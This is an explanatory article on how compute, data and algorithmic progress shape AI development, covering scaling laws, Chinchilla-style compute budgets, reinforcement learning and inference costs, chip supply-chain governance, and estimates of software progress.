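# Compute, data and tools as limits on AI development

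## What are compute and data, and how does AI performance depend on them?

Companies train today's AI systems by running large amounts of data through a network and adjusting its numbers until it performs well. The two main inputs are compute and data. Compute is the computing power used to train, test or run AI systems, and people count it either in arithmetic operations or in the chips that carry them out. Data is the material a system learns from: text, code, images, and tasks whose results a person or a program can check.

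The amounts of compute and data used in AI have both grown quickly. *Trends in AI*, which the research institute Epoch AI keeps up to date, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or some 10,000-fold in all. Performance improved over the same years, so many forecasts assume that access to compute and data sets the pace of AI progress. Others attribute the pace to ideas, or to the institutions that develop and apply them. This disagreement is hard to follow or settle without knowing how compute and data each affect a model.

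### How developers make and run a language model

A language model predicts text. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. Its predictions depend on its parameters (or weights), the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and copying them is enough to copy the model.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training software measures the error by comparing those probabilities with the actual next token, calculates how a small change to each parameter would have altered that error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens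 or hundreds of thousands of chips.

A pretrained model is good at continuing documents but poor at acting as an assistant, so developers train it further. A growing part of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule or a human judge rewards the better attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make similar attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can score the attempts by comparing an answer with the known one or by running the code. Developers supply the tasks and the means of checking them, and the model generates the rest of the data itself.

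Running a trained model is called inference. The model produces one token at a time, and each token requires a new pass through its parameters. Since late 2024, the leading models have also learned to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, so a hard question can use far more compute than an easy one.

### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that AI depends on compute and data may mean that these inputs are necessary, that they are sufficient, or that they are what currently limits progress. People often switch between these claims while arguing, but evidence for one does little to support the others.

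The claim that AI performance depends on compute and data can mean that nobody can build a capable system without large amounts of both. Some of each is obviously necessary, so the useful questions are how much, and whether that amount changes over time. For compute, the relevant evidence is the least anyone has used each year to build a system of a given ability. If that minimum keeps falling, the amount of compute needed depends on the methods available at the time.

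A stronger claim is that compute and data are sufficient, meaning that adding more of them to known methods will keep producing more capable systems. A fair test would keep the method fixed, increase compute and data over a wide range, and check whether abilities keep improving, since a better training statistic would not settle the question.

A binding constraint is the input whose increase would speed progress most, given the present amounts of the others. A bakery needs flour, but when every oven is full, more flour won't produce more bread. Evidence that compute is the binding constraint would have to compare how much ten times the chips would speed up a laboratory's progress today with how much more good researchers, better training tasks or a faster-moving organisation would. Someone who thinks ideas or institutions are the binding constraint can consistently accept that compute is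 necessary, and even that it would be enough in the long run.

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute. They are the field's best quantitative evidence of how performance depends on these inputs. Researchers fit them with the method held fixed, so they mostly show how much data and compute is enough to reach a given error with that method.

### Counting the compute

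The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the total is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived the rule by counting operations. To process one token, the model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter. The rule leaves out some operations, chiefly those that relate each token to the others in a long text, but this seldom matters much. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) did the full count for six models and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times what the rule gives.

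Hoffmann and his co-workers at DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training took 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

Converting this compute into chip time requires the chip's top speed and its utilisation, the share of that speed a real training run achieves. Epoch AI uses a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second for Nvidia's H800 chip and assumes that pretraining reaches 15% to 35% of it. At 25%, one chip performs about 2.1 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the Chinchilla run would take about 27,500 chip-days, or four weeks on a thousand chips. It would take about 46,000 chip-days at 15% utilisation and just under 20,000 at 35%. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of the largest known data centre in November 2026 at the equivalent of 1.5 million chips of about this speed, which could do the same arithmetic in under half an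 hour if the work could be divided among that many chips.

Many current models send each token through only part of the network, so N in the formula counts only the parameters used for a given token. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its MAI-Thinking-1 has a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active at a time. Inference needs no backward pass, so it takes about 2N operations per token. Inference has therefore used as much compute as pretraining once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

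### The scaling law

Researchers measure a model's error by its loss, the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or about 13.5%. Lower is better. Hoffmann and his co-workers fitted this formula to the losses of more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the added loss from finite size, since a network with N parameters can only approximate the perfect predictor, however much text it is trained on. B/D^β is the added loss from stopping training after D tokens. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The formula assumes that every token is new, and repeated text needs extra terms. These terms matter more now that training is running short of fresh data, as Baron,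 Berman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*.

The constants in the original paper were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and fitted the formula again. The original fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding had made matters worse. Their corrected version is

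L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

With these constants, one can take Chinchilla's budget of 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP and split it in different ways.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 trillion | 2,000 | 0.182 | 0.032 | 2.031 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 140 billion | 0.2 | 0.037 | 0.175 | 2.028 |

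The small model has too few parameters to make full use of its training text, while the huge one has too little text for its size. The middle row gives the best result, and the same reasoning applies to any budget. With compute fixed, making the model 1% larger means training it on about 1% fewer tokens. That cuts the size penalty by about 0.35% and raises the data penalty by about 0.37%, so the best split is the one where the two penalties are nearly equal. A larger budget should then shrink both together. Because the two exponents are so close, this means increasing model size (N) and training tokens (D) at about the same rate, each roughly with the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times more text, which keeps the ratio near 20 tokens per parameter.

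The formula also shows why returns diminish. Using ten times Chinchilla's compute, divided well between model size and data, lowers the predicted loss from 1.974 to 1.921. Another tenfold increase lowers it to 1.886. Each step removes about a third of the remaining gap to E but takes ten times as much compute as the step before. Increasing only model size or only data eventually does worse. For example, a 70-billion-parameter model with unlimited fresh text would never get below 1.899.

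All these numbers apply to one training recipe and one kind of data. Better algorithms and better data change them, and the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability is called software progress. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a striking recent example. The company, which does not have the 100,000 chips of a large laboratory, matched the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 50 times fewer FLOP, roughly half of what was used to train GPT-3 in 2020. This result is evidence that the compute needed for a given capability is not fixed. Compute still appears to matter, because Magic then trained with ten times more of it, and the larger run had a lower prediction error than every publicly available open base model.

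### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The 20-to-1 ratio replaced very different advice from a 2020 paper by Kaplan and his co-workers, most of them at OpenAI. They showed that loss falls along smooth power laws in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. They also saw that the gains taper off when one input is held fixed while another grows. But they concluded that a tenfold increase in compute should go mostly into size, with a model 5.5 times larger trained on only 1.8 times more text. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was also trained on 300 billion tokens.

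Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference largely to how the 2020 study scheduled its training steps. Training software adjusts a model in large steps early in a run and small ones near the end, and the small steps bring the loss down. The 2020 study used the same schedule for every model and measured losses partway through. A run measured at its midpoint has a higher loss than a run planned to end there, so the study underestimated how well models perform after short training on less data. This contributed to its conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. Most of the 2020 models were also very small.

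The DeepMind team estimated the best split in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for various lengths and picked the lowest loss at each level of compute; they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, which gave U-shaped loss curves with a clear minimum; and they fitted the formula above. By all three methods, size and data should grow about equally. The team then tested this at full scale by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. Part of the gain probably came from other changes, such as a better optimiser, the routine that updates the parameters. Still, Chinchilla did better on 51 of the 57 subjects, and the corrected formula puts the two models' losses only about 0.03 apart,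 so small differences in loss can matter a lot for performance.

### Where the compute goes now

Few developers still train at 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards, when every token takes 2N operations. If usage will be heavy, it is better to train a smaller model for longer than the formula recommends. In Epoch AI's data, Meta's Llama 3-70B (April 2024) has 214 tokens per parameter and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B has 554. Moonshot's Kimi K2 (July 2025) had 484 per active parameter. The smallest Llama 3 had about 1,900, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). With 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, it took about a fifth more compute to train than Chinchilla but needs about a ninth as much compute per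 token to run.

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) tested such long training on 47 models, at ratios from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and found no point at which extra text stopped improving them, though the largest had only 6 billion parameters. For a while the leading models even shrank. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* dates the start of this decline to 2023 and puts GPT-4o at around 200 billion parameters, probably a tenth of GPT-4's size.

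The larger change is that compute has moved into reinforcement learning and inference. According to the headline of a September 2025 article in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* collection, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but GPT-6 probably would not repeat this. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributes the major gains of late 2025 to growing compute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

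Does reinforcement learning follow a law of its own? Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on the question, mostly training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They measured the pass rate R, the share of attempts at unseen problems that succeed, and found that it follows an S-shaped curve in compute:

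R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and R_max is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and b sets how steeply the pass rate rises. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run predicted the second half well, so reinforcement learning can be as predictable as pretraining, at least with a stable training recipe.

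The ceilings differed between recipes, which is a problem for the view that compute is enough. Computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and on the fitted curve no amount of extra compute would have made up for omitting that change. Some methods that led at small amounts of compute fell behind at larger ones. The exact ceilings should be treated with caution, because a pass rate cannot exceed 1, so any curve for it must flatten somewhere, and because a larger model also raised the ceiling. Microsoft AI describes sustained gains that are linear in the logarithm of compute, which is also how the middle of an S-curve looks.

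It is unsettled how much of a training compute budget should go to reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. OpenAI raised the amount of compute it used for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) presents a joint scaling law for the two stages, in which the best share of total compute for reinforcement learning is about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters and about 28% for one of 680 million. Those models are tiny by commercial standards, and extending the trend to a model a thousand times larger would be a guess.

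Compute can also be used for inference, which the philosopher Toby Ord has argued is more productive. He compared the slopes of two charts that OpenAI published for o1. A hundredfold increase in inference raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to about 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need some 10,000 times more compute to match a hundredfold increase in inference. Because training is a one-off expense and inference recurs with every question, Ord expects a lasting cost burden. In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer answers useful. It disputes the rest, arguing that the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, that newer training methods yield larger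 gains for the same increase in compute, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. The 10,000 figure does look weak. But if much of the benefit comes through longer answers, a laboratory short of chips has to ration its models' use as well as their training.

### What a given loss is worth

These pretraining formulas predict loss, which is an average over all kinds of text, and most of any text is spelling, grammar and stock phrases. They don't predict what a model will be able to do or, for example, whether the next 0.05 drop in loss will bring better poetry or the ability to find a bug in a program.

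Some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Models up to a certain size answer at random, and somewhat larger ones do well. van Duijn and colleagues discuss this "emergence" alongside a well-known objection, that the jump comes from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right half the time succeeds about once in a thousand tries. At 80% per token it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Smooth improvement per token therefore produces a sharp rise in the score. The objection explains the jump, but it is of limited help to forecasters, because someone using a program or a proof needs every token to be right.

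Choosing a smoother measure does not always help either. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how task performance depends on pretraining loss and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely. Performance sometimes falls as models grow. In one test, the model sees several bets in which the wise choice won, and then has to judge a wise bet that lost. Models trained with less compute score near chance, but scores drop below chance at around 10^22 FLOP of training, apparently because the models pick up the misleading pattern in the examples.

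*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) summarises work which found that models with the same loss have the same abilities when they are pretrained on the same data, even if their sizes and designs differ. A developer can therefore forecast the next model's loss and expect its abilities to match those of any other model that reached that loss on the same data. If no model has reached that loss yet, the developer has to train one to find out what it can do.

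## How does making an AI system differ from building a physical artefact?

Aircraft engineers can usually learn whether a design will fly by testing a scale model in a wind tunnel and correcting for the difference in size, so they expect few surprises on the first flight. AI developers can similarly forecast a larger model's loss from small training runs, but they often have to train the larger model to learn what it can do. Comparing AI with aircraft, drugs and nuclear weapons helps to identify which parts of AI development a shortage of materials could hold up.

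| | AI model | Aircraft | Drug | Nuclear weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What making it uses up | Chip time, electricity and staff time, but not the data | Metal, composites and labour | Chemicals, laboratory work and years of trials | Enriched uranium or plutonium |
| Cost of a second copy | Almost nothing to copy, but running it takes hardware | Tens of millions of dollars or more for an airliner | Often cents per pill | Another full load of nuclear material |
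| Do small trials predict the result? | Loss, yes; abilities, often not | Mostly | Poorly | Usually, with some large errors |
| Improvement after release | Easy, by further training | Possible, one aircraft at a time | A changed molecule is a new drug | Possible, by rebuilding each warhead |
| Rare material | None in the model itself | Small amounts of special metals | Seldom | Yes |

Among physical artefacts, drugs are the most like AI systems in how hard they are to predict. A compound that works in mice often does nothing for patients, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Weapons designers have also made bad predictions. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, a thermonuclear bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because its designers had wrongly treated lithium-7, the more common form of lithium in the fuel, as nearly inert (Nielsen, 2026,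 *Which Future?*).

AI differs most from the other three in how it can be improved after release. An airline that wants a modified wing has to take each aircraft out of service. A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it further, then replace the file and give every user the new version the same day. It loses this control once it publishes the weights, because people keep the copies they have downloaded and can train them as they like. Sastry and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that this further training needs little compute and can make a model less safe.

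### Rival and nonrival inputs

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, as with a litre of jet fuel. A nonrival good, such as a theorem or a recipe, can serve any number of people at once. A good of either kind is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. Romer (1989), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of economic growth on the observation that technology is nonrival and only partly excludable.

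Write A for the stock of ideas, X for all the rival inputs (workers, machines, materials) and Y(A, X) for the output they produce. A firm can double its output by building an identical second factory. It needs twice as much X but the same A, because both factories can use the same designs:

Y(A, 2X) = 2 × Y(A, X)

If the firm doubles its stock of useful ideas as well, its output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns, and it makes ordinary competition unworkable. Suppose a firm pays a fixed cost K to develop a product and a marginal cost c for each unit it sells. Its average cost over q units is K/q + c, which is always more than c. If competition pushes the price down to c, the firm never recovers K. Romer concluded that firms in such markets need some monopoly power to pay for their research.

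AI models fit this description well. If a model costs $300 million to train and $1 per million tokens to run, training adds another $1 per million when the company sells 300 trillion tokens, and ten cents when it sells ten times as many. Drugs have a similar cost structure, with expensive trials and cheap pills, though each pill treats only one patient.

Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, extended the idea to data. Any number of firms can use the same medical files or driving records simultaneously, so society would gain if data circulated widely. But firms may hoard it for fear that a competitor will use it to displace them. In their model, giving consumers the rights to their own data comes close to the best outcome, because consumers weigh their privacy against the money from selling to many buyers.

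The Center for Growth and Opportunity, an American research centre, has objected that these conclusions depend on how one defines data and rivalry. The definition matters for AI because a set of training problems works just as well when two laboratories have it, but no longer gives either a lead over the other. A laboratory therefore has good reason to keep its best data secret, and a developer can lack data that already exists and would cost nothing to copy.

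Compute is rival, since a chip that is processing one company's tokens cannot process another's at the same time. Unlike uranium, compute cannot be stored for later use, so an hour in which a chip sits idle is lost. Training uses chip-hours to produce weights, which are nonrival, and leaves the data intact. A model learns less each time it trains on the same text, so a developer can exhaust the text's benefit, but the text remains available to everyone else.

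### Copying a model and running it

A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in half a byte, is a file of 500 gigabytes, or 4,000 gigabits. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can send it in 400 seconds, which is under seven minutes. The copy is exact, and the sender still has the original.

Running the copy is harder than making it. The chips have to read parameters for every token they produce, so the whole model needs to sit in fast memory next to the processors. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of this memory. The weights would fill the memory of more than six H100s, and an operator would probably use a standard server with eight. The remaining 140 gigabytes would hold the data the model keeps about conversations in progress, which grows as the conversations get longer. Sastry and colleagues put the need at perhaps a few dozen chips in 2024. Storing each parameter in half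 a byte can reduce the number of chips needed.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At that price, an eight-chip server running one copy of a model costs $12 to $24 an hour, or roughly $105,000 to $210,000 a year. The copy can serve many people at once, because the chips can read the model's parameters once and use them to advance a whole batch of conversations. When the server is full, serving more people requires another server at the same price. A million loaded copies of the model need 8 million chips.

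The world's stock of hardware limits how many copies of an AI system can work at the same time, although the limit is high. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million AI agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. This limit matters to a company that wants a hundred million automated workers, but it would not stop a criminal group that wants ten.

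Someone who steals a model's weights, by hacking or with an insider's help, avoids the entire cost of training, and the owner may not notice because nothing is missing. A company can slow the theft by restricting outgoing traffic. At 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take more than four and a half days, which gives security staff some chance of spotting it. A thief who succeeds can often compress the model to run on hardware that could not have trained it.

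### Does AI spread more easily than nuclear weapons?

A uranium bomb needs a high concentration of uranium-235, the form that readily sustains fission. According to *Governability-By-Design*, an essay on why the world has avoided nuclear catastrophe, natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and only 0.7% uranium-235. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5% uranium-235, and weapons usually need about 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as enough for a possible bomb. Even a perfect plant would need about 3.6 tonnes of natural uranium to extract that much, and real plants need considerably more. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) calls enrichment, together with the reprocessing of spent fuel, the most proliferation-sensitive stage of production. A government that controls these steps can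 prevent most attempts at a bomb, even by people who know how to design one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that AI faces no such barrier. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he granted that governments could regulate the few hugely expensive machines then known as supercomputers. But efforts against nuclear proliferation could concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium, while ordinary computers were everywhere, even in watches and dishwashers. He thought that a lack of knowledge kept people from building dangerous AI, and that once they had the knowledge, they would need no large, conspicuous plant. In an analogy he admitted was a little overdramatic, he compared this to a world where cars and ships were already running on lumps of enriched uranium when the physicist Leo Szilard first thought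 of the chain reaction.

Yudkowsky thought that the better the computers, the less a builder needs to understand about intelligence. His extreme case was natural selection, which produced human minds with no understanding at all but used an enormous amount of computation. He did not expect regulation of large machines to prevent AI altogether, since laptops eventually become as powerful as earlier supercomputers. He thought it doubtful at best that computing power was the only thing that made AI possible.

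Worries that AI systems will spread easily are still common. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) models its approach to advanced AI on nuclear strategy and warns that the proliferation of AI systems skilled in hacking or virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe.

### Why chips are easier to control than knowledge

Sastry and colleagues agree that data, algorithms and weights are hard to contain once they are public, and cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. But ordinary chips, such as those in dishwashers, are no use for training a leading model. They estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, and less than 1% of advanced chips. They name four properties that make these chips easier to govern than the other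 inputs: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain.

Large clusters can be detected by their size and their demand for power and cooling. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described clusters that used dozens of megawatts. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, according to Epoch AI, so the largest sites have become much harder to hide. But inspectors who find a data centre still do not know what it is computing, and a developer might eventually be able to split training across many smaller sites.

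Compute is excludable because whoever has the chips can disconnect a user or switch off the power. Even a hacker loses access once the owner notices. Compute is also quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good way to count talent.

The concentration of the supply chain is probably the most important of the four. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that TSMC uses to print the circuits. By comparison, each good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on the vulnerability of chip factories, reports that 20 manufacturers could make chips of the old 130-nanometre generation, but only five could make those of the later 20- and 22-nanometre generations. It attributes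 this decline to economies of scale, which would make small, scattered factories slow and expensive. If so, attempts to evade regulation by decentralising production would themselves slow progress.

Sastry and colleagues compare training an AI model with enriching uranium, with chips corresponding to centrifuges and data centres to enrichment plants. They acknowledge that the analogy has weaknesses. Chips don't emit radiation that could be detected at a port. More seriously, a trained model can be copied. Someone who steals 25 kilograms of enriched uranium has material for about one bomb, and the owner has 25 kilograms less, whereas someone who steals a model's weights can run as many copies as their hardware allows.

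Knowledge of nuclear bomb design can be copied, as a model's weights can, but it has often not been enough for proliferation because a builder still needs fissile material and people with practical experience. A model's weights already contain the result of training, which is the expensive step. If a company or a thief publishes them, someone with moderate skill in machine learning can use the model without the compute needed to train it. Controlling chips can therefore limit who trains the next model, but it does much less to control models that already exist.

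### Frontier costs and catch-up costs

Developing frontier AI now takes far more money than developing artefacts such as watches and dishwashers. Epoch AI estimates that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run for frontier models grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, a trend that would take the largest runs past a billion dollars by 2027. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 to estimate that the cost has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. Yudkowsky had imagined a promising prototype attracting $100 million of speculative money, enough to increase its computing power a thousandfold. By comparison, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some developers can't buy enough chips even if they have the money. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that DeepSeek's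 chief executive told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei chips for a frontier model and could get 16,000.

Yet much of this spending goes on finding out what works. Epoch AI's cost study attributed 29% to 49% of the development cost of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra to research staff, and the hardware share included compute for experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that about 10% of that went to final training runs. The share was about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (training data that models generate) and models that the companies never released.

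One company's use of the lessons from this work does not prevent others from using them. Denain and Wu note that a competitor who learns them might reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. If so, followers should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, so the evidence from three companies is inconclusive.

Magic's run, which matched an open model that used far more compute, is better evidence that good methods can replace much of the hardware. Its roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP would take about 180,000 chip-hours on H800 chips at 25% utilisation, and would cost between $270,000 and $540,000 at the rental prices above. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for extra scrutiny in a 2023 US executive order, would cost $170 million to $340 million. Magic's run depended on research that cost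 far more than the run itself, but anyone who learned its methods could skip most of that research.

Yudkowsky was thus wrong about today's frontier, where a shortage of chips keeps out nearly everyone and governments have something physical to control. He was closer to the truth about what happens once a few companies have shown that a capability is possible. The hardware needed to match it then shrinks, and knowledge becomes a larger part of what a newcomer lacks. Sastry and colleagues also expect progress in hardware and software to gradually weaken control over compute, and they advise using the time this control provides to build defences against the capabilities that will spread.

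### The physical things behind a model

A model's weights are only a file, but the chips used to train and run it come from some of the most elaborate factories in the world. *Slowing Moore's Law* compares the cost of these factories with that of the Manhattan Project, which cost $25 billion to $30 billion in 2012 dollars and employed 130,000 people. A TSMC factory for the generation of chips planned for 2028 will cost more than $32 billion. Intel planned to use 24,000 tons of reinforcing steel, 21,000 tons of structural steel and about 10.5 million hours of labour to build one of its factories. ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines took decades to develop.

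Much of the progress that a report of a new algorithm can bring in a day therefore takes years to achieve through hardware. A laboratory can adopt a better training method as soon as its staff understand it, but a second chip factory needs its own land, permits, machines and trained workers, just as a second aircraft needs its own wings. A chip design is nonrival, meaning that many firms can use it at once, but factory time spent on one order is unavailable for another. Power stations and data centres face similar limits, and the New Carlisle site alone represents about $35 billion of capital. Leading laboratories have so far increased their compute faster than the world total has grown, partly because other users hold so many of the chips that the laboratories have had room to increase their share. Epoch AI expects that within a few years their growth may depend more directly on total chip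 production.

Data can also have physical lead times. A program can generate and check millions of coding exercises overnight, but a medical trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, and a field trial of a new wheat variety has to wait for the harvest. More money can speed up data collection when observations can be made in parallel. A thousand cars can record about as much driving in a day as one car records in a thousand days, and every laboratory with access can then copy the recordings. Adding a thousand patients to the medical trial makes the survival estimate more precise but doesn't shorten the five-year wait.

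## How much of past progress came from compute, data and algorithms?

How much a chip shortage would slow AI depends partly on how much past progress came from other sources. The researcher Andrej Karpathy estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. By early 2026, he could train an equally good model for $73 with his open-source program nanochat. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) guessed that this roughly 600-fold saving came from cheaper hardware (6-fold), better learning algorithms (5-fold), code that uses chips more efficiently (2.5-fold) and better data (8-fold). These factors multiply to 600, but so do many other sets of four numbers, and the individual contributions are much harder to measure than the total saving.

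### Software progress and effective compute

Many papers use "algorithmic progress" to mean software progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, although few separate better algorithms from better data. Researchers usually estimate it by measuring how much capability has improved, subtracting what the growth in compute would have achieved with an unchanged method, and crediting the rest to software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output left over after accounting for labour and capital. The software estimate also includes the effects of anything researchers fail to measure.

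A pair of scaling curves shows how to read off an efficiency gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models of two designs on the same kind of text. The older design, the LSTM, reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The Transformer, which dates from 2017 and underlies today's language models, can look back at every earlier token directly. With C as training compute in FLOP and L as the loss, the fitted curves are

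LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

Suppose the target is a loss of 5.3. Setting each formula equal to 5.3 and solving for C gives about 8.5 × 10^15 FLOP for the LSTM and 1.2 × 10^15 for the Transformer. The efficiency gain is the ratio of the two, or about 7. (Gundlach and colleagues report 7.9; the constants above are rounded.)

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain of a new method over an older one, so it is meaningful only relative to the older method. A Transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP has an effective compute of 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP, because an LSTM would need that much to do as well. Most estimates are based on the assumption that the gain is a fixed property of the new method.

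### Estimates from released models

Most later work starts from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known sizes, amounts of training text and losses on three standard collections of text. They then changed the Chinchilla formula so that each parameter and each token counts for more every year:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

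Y is the year of release, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the fitted growth rates. Compute is proportional to N × D, so software makes effective compute grow at the rate a + b. In the preferred fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

The estimates by Ho and his co-workers, extended over 2014 to 2023, imply a 22,000-fold gain from software. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. Ho and his co-workers called this extrapolation naive. No newer model in their data matched an older one with even 10,000 times less compute, partly because nobody had trained the old designs on a huge scale. Their estimate also leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. It remains influential, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies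 on a 2024 study for its range of 2- to 6-fold a year.

Better algorithms and more data tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that additional training text has very little effect in the fit. The exponent for data is around 0.04, about a ninth of the 0.366 in the corrected Chinchilla formula. If the fit understates the effect of extra text, some of the improvement due to that text is wrongly counted as algorithmic progress over time. As a first pass, Whitfill estimates that this progress is overstated by a factor of nine. If that correction applied to the whole growth rate, the compute needed for a given loss would have fallen by about 10% a year, rather than by more than 60%.

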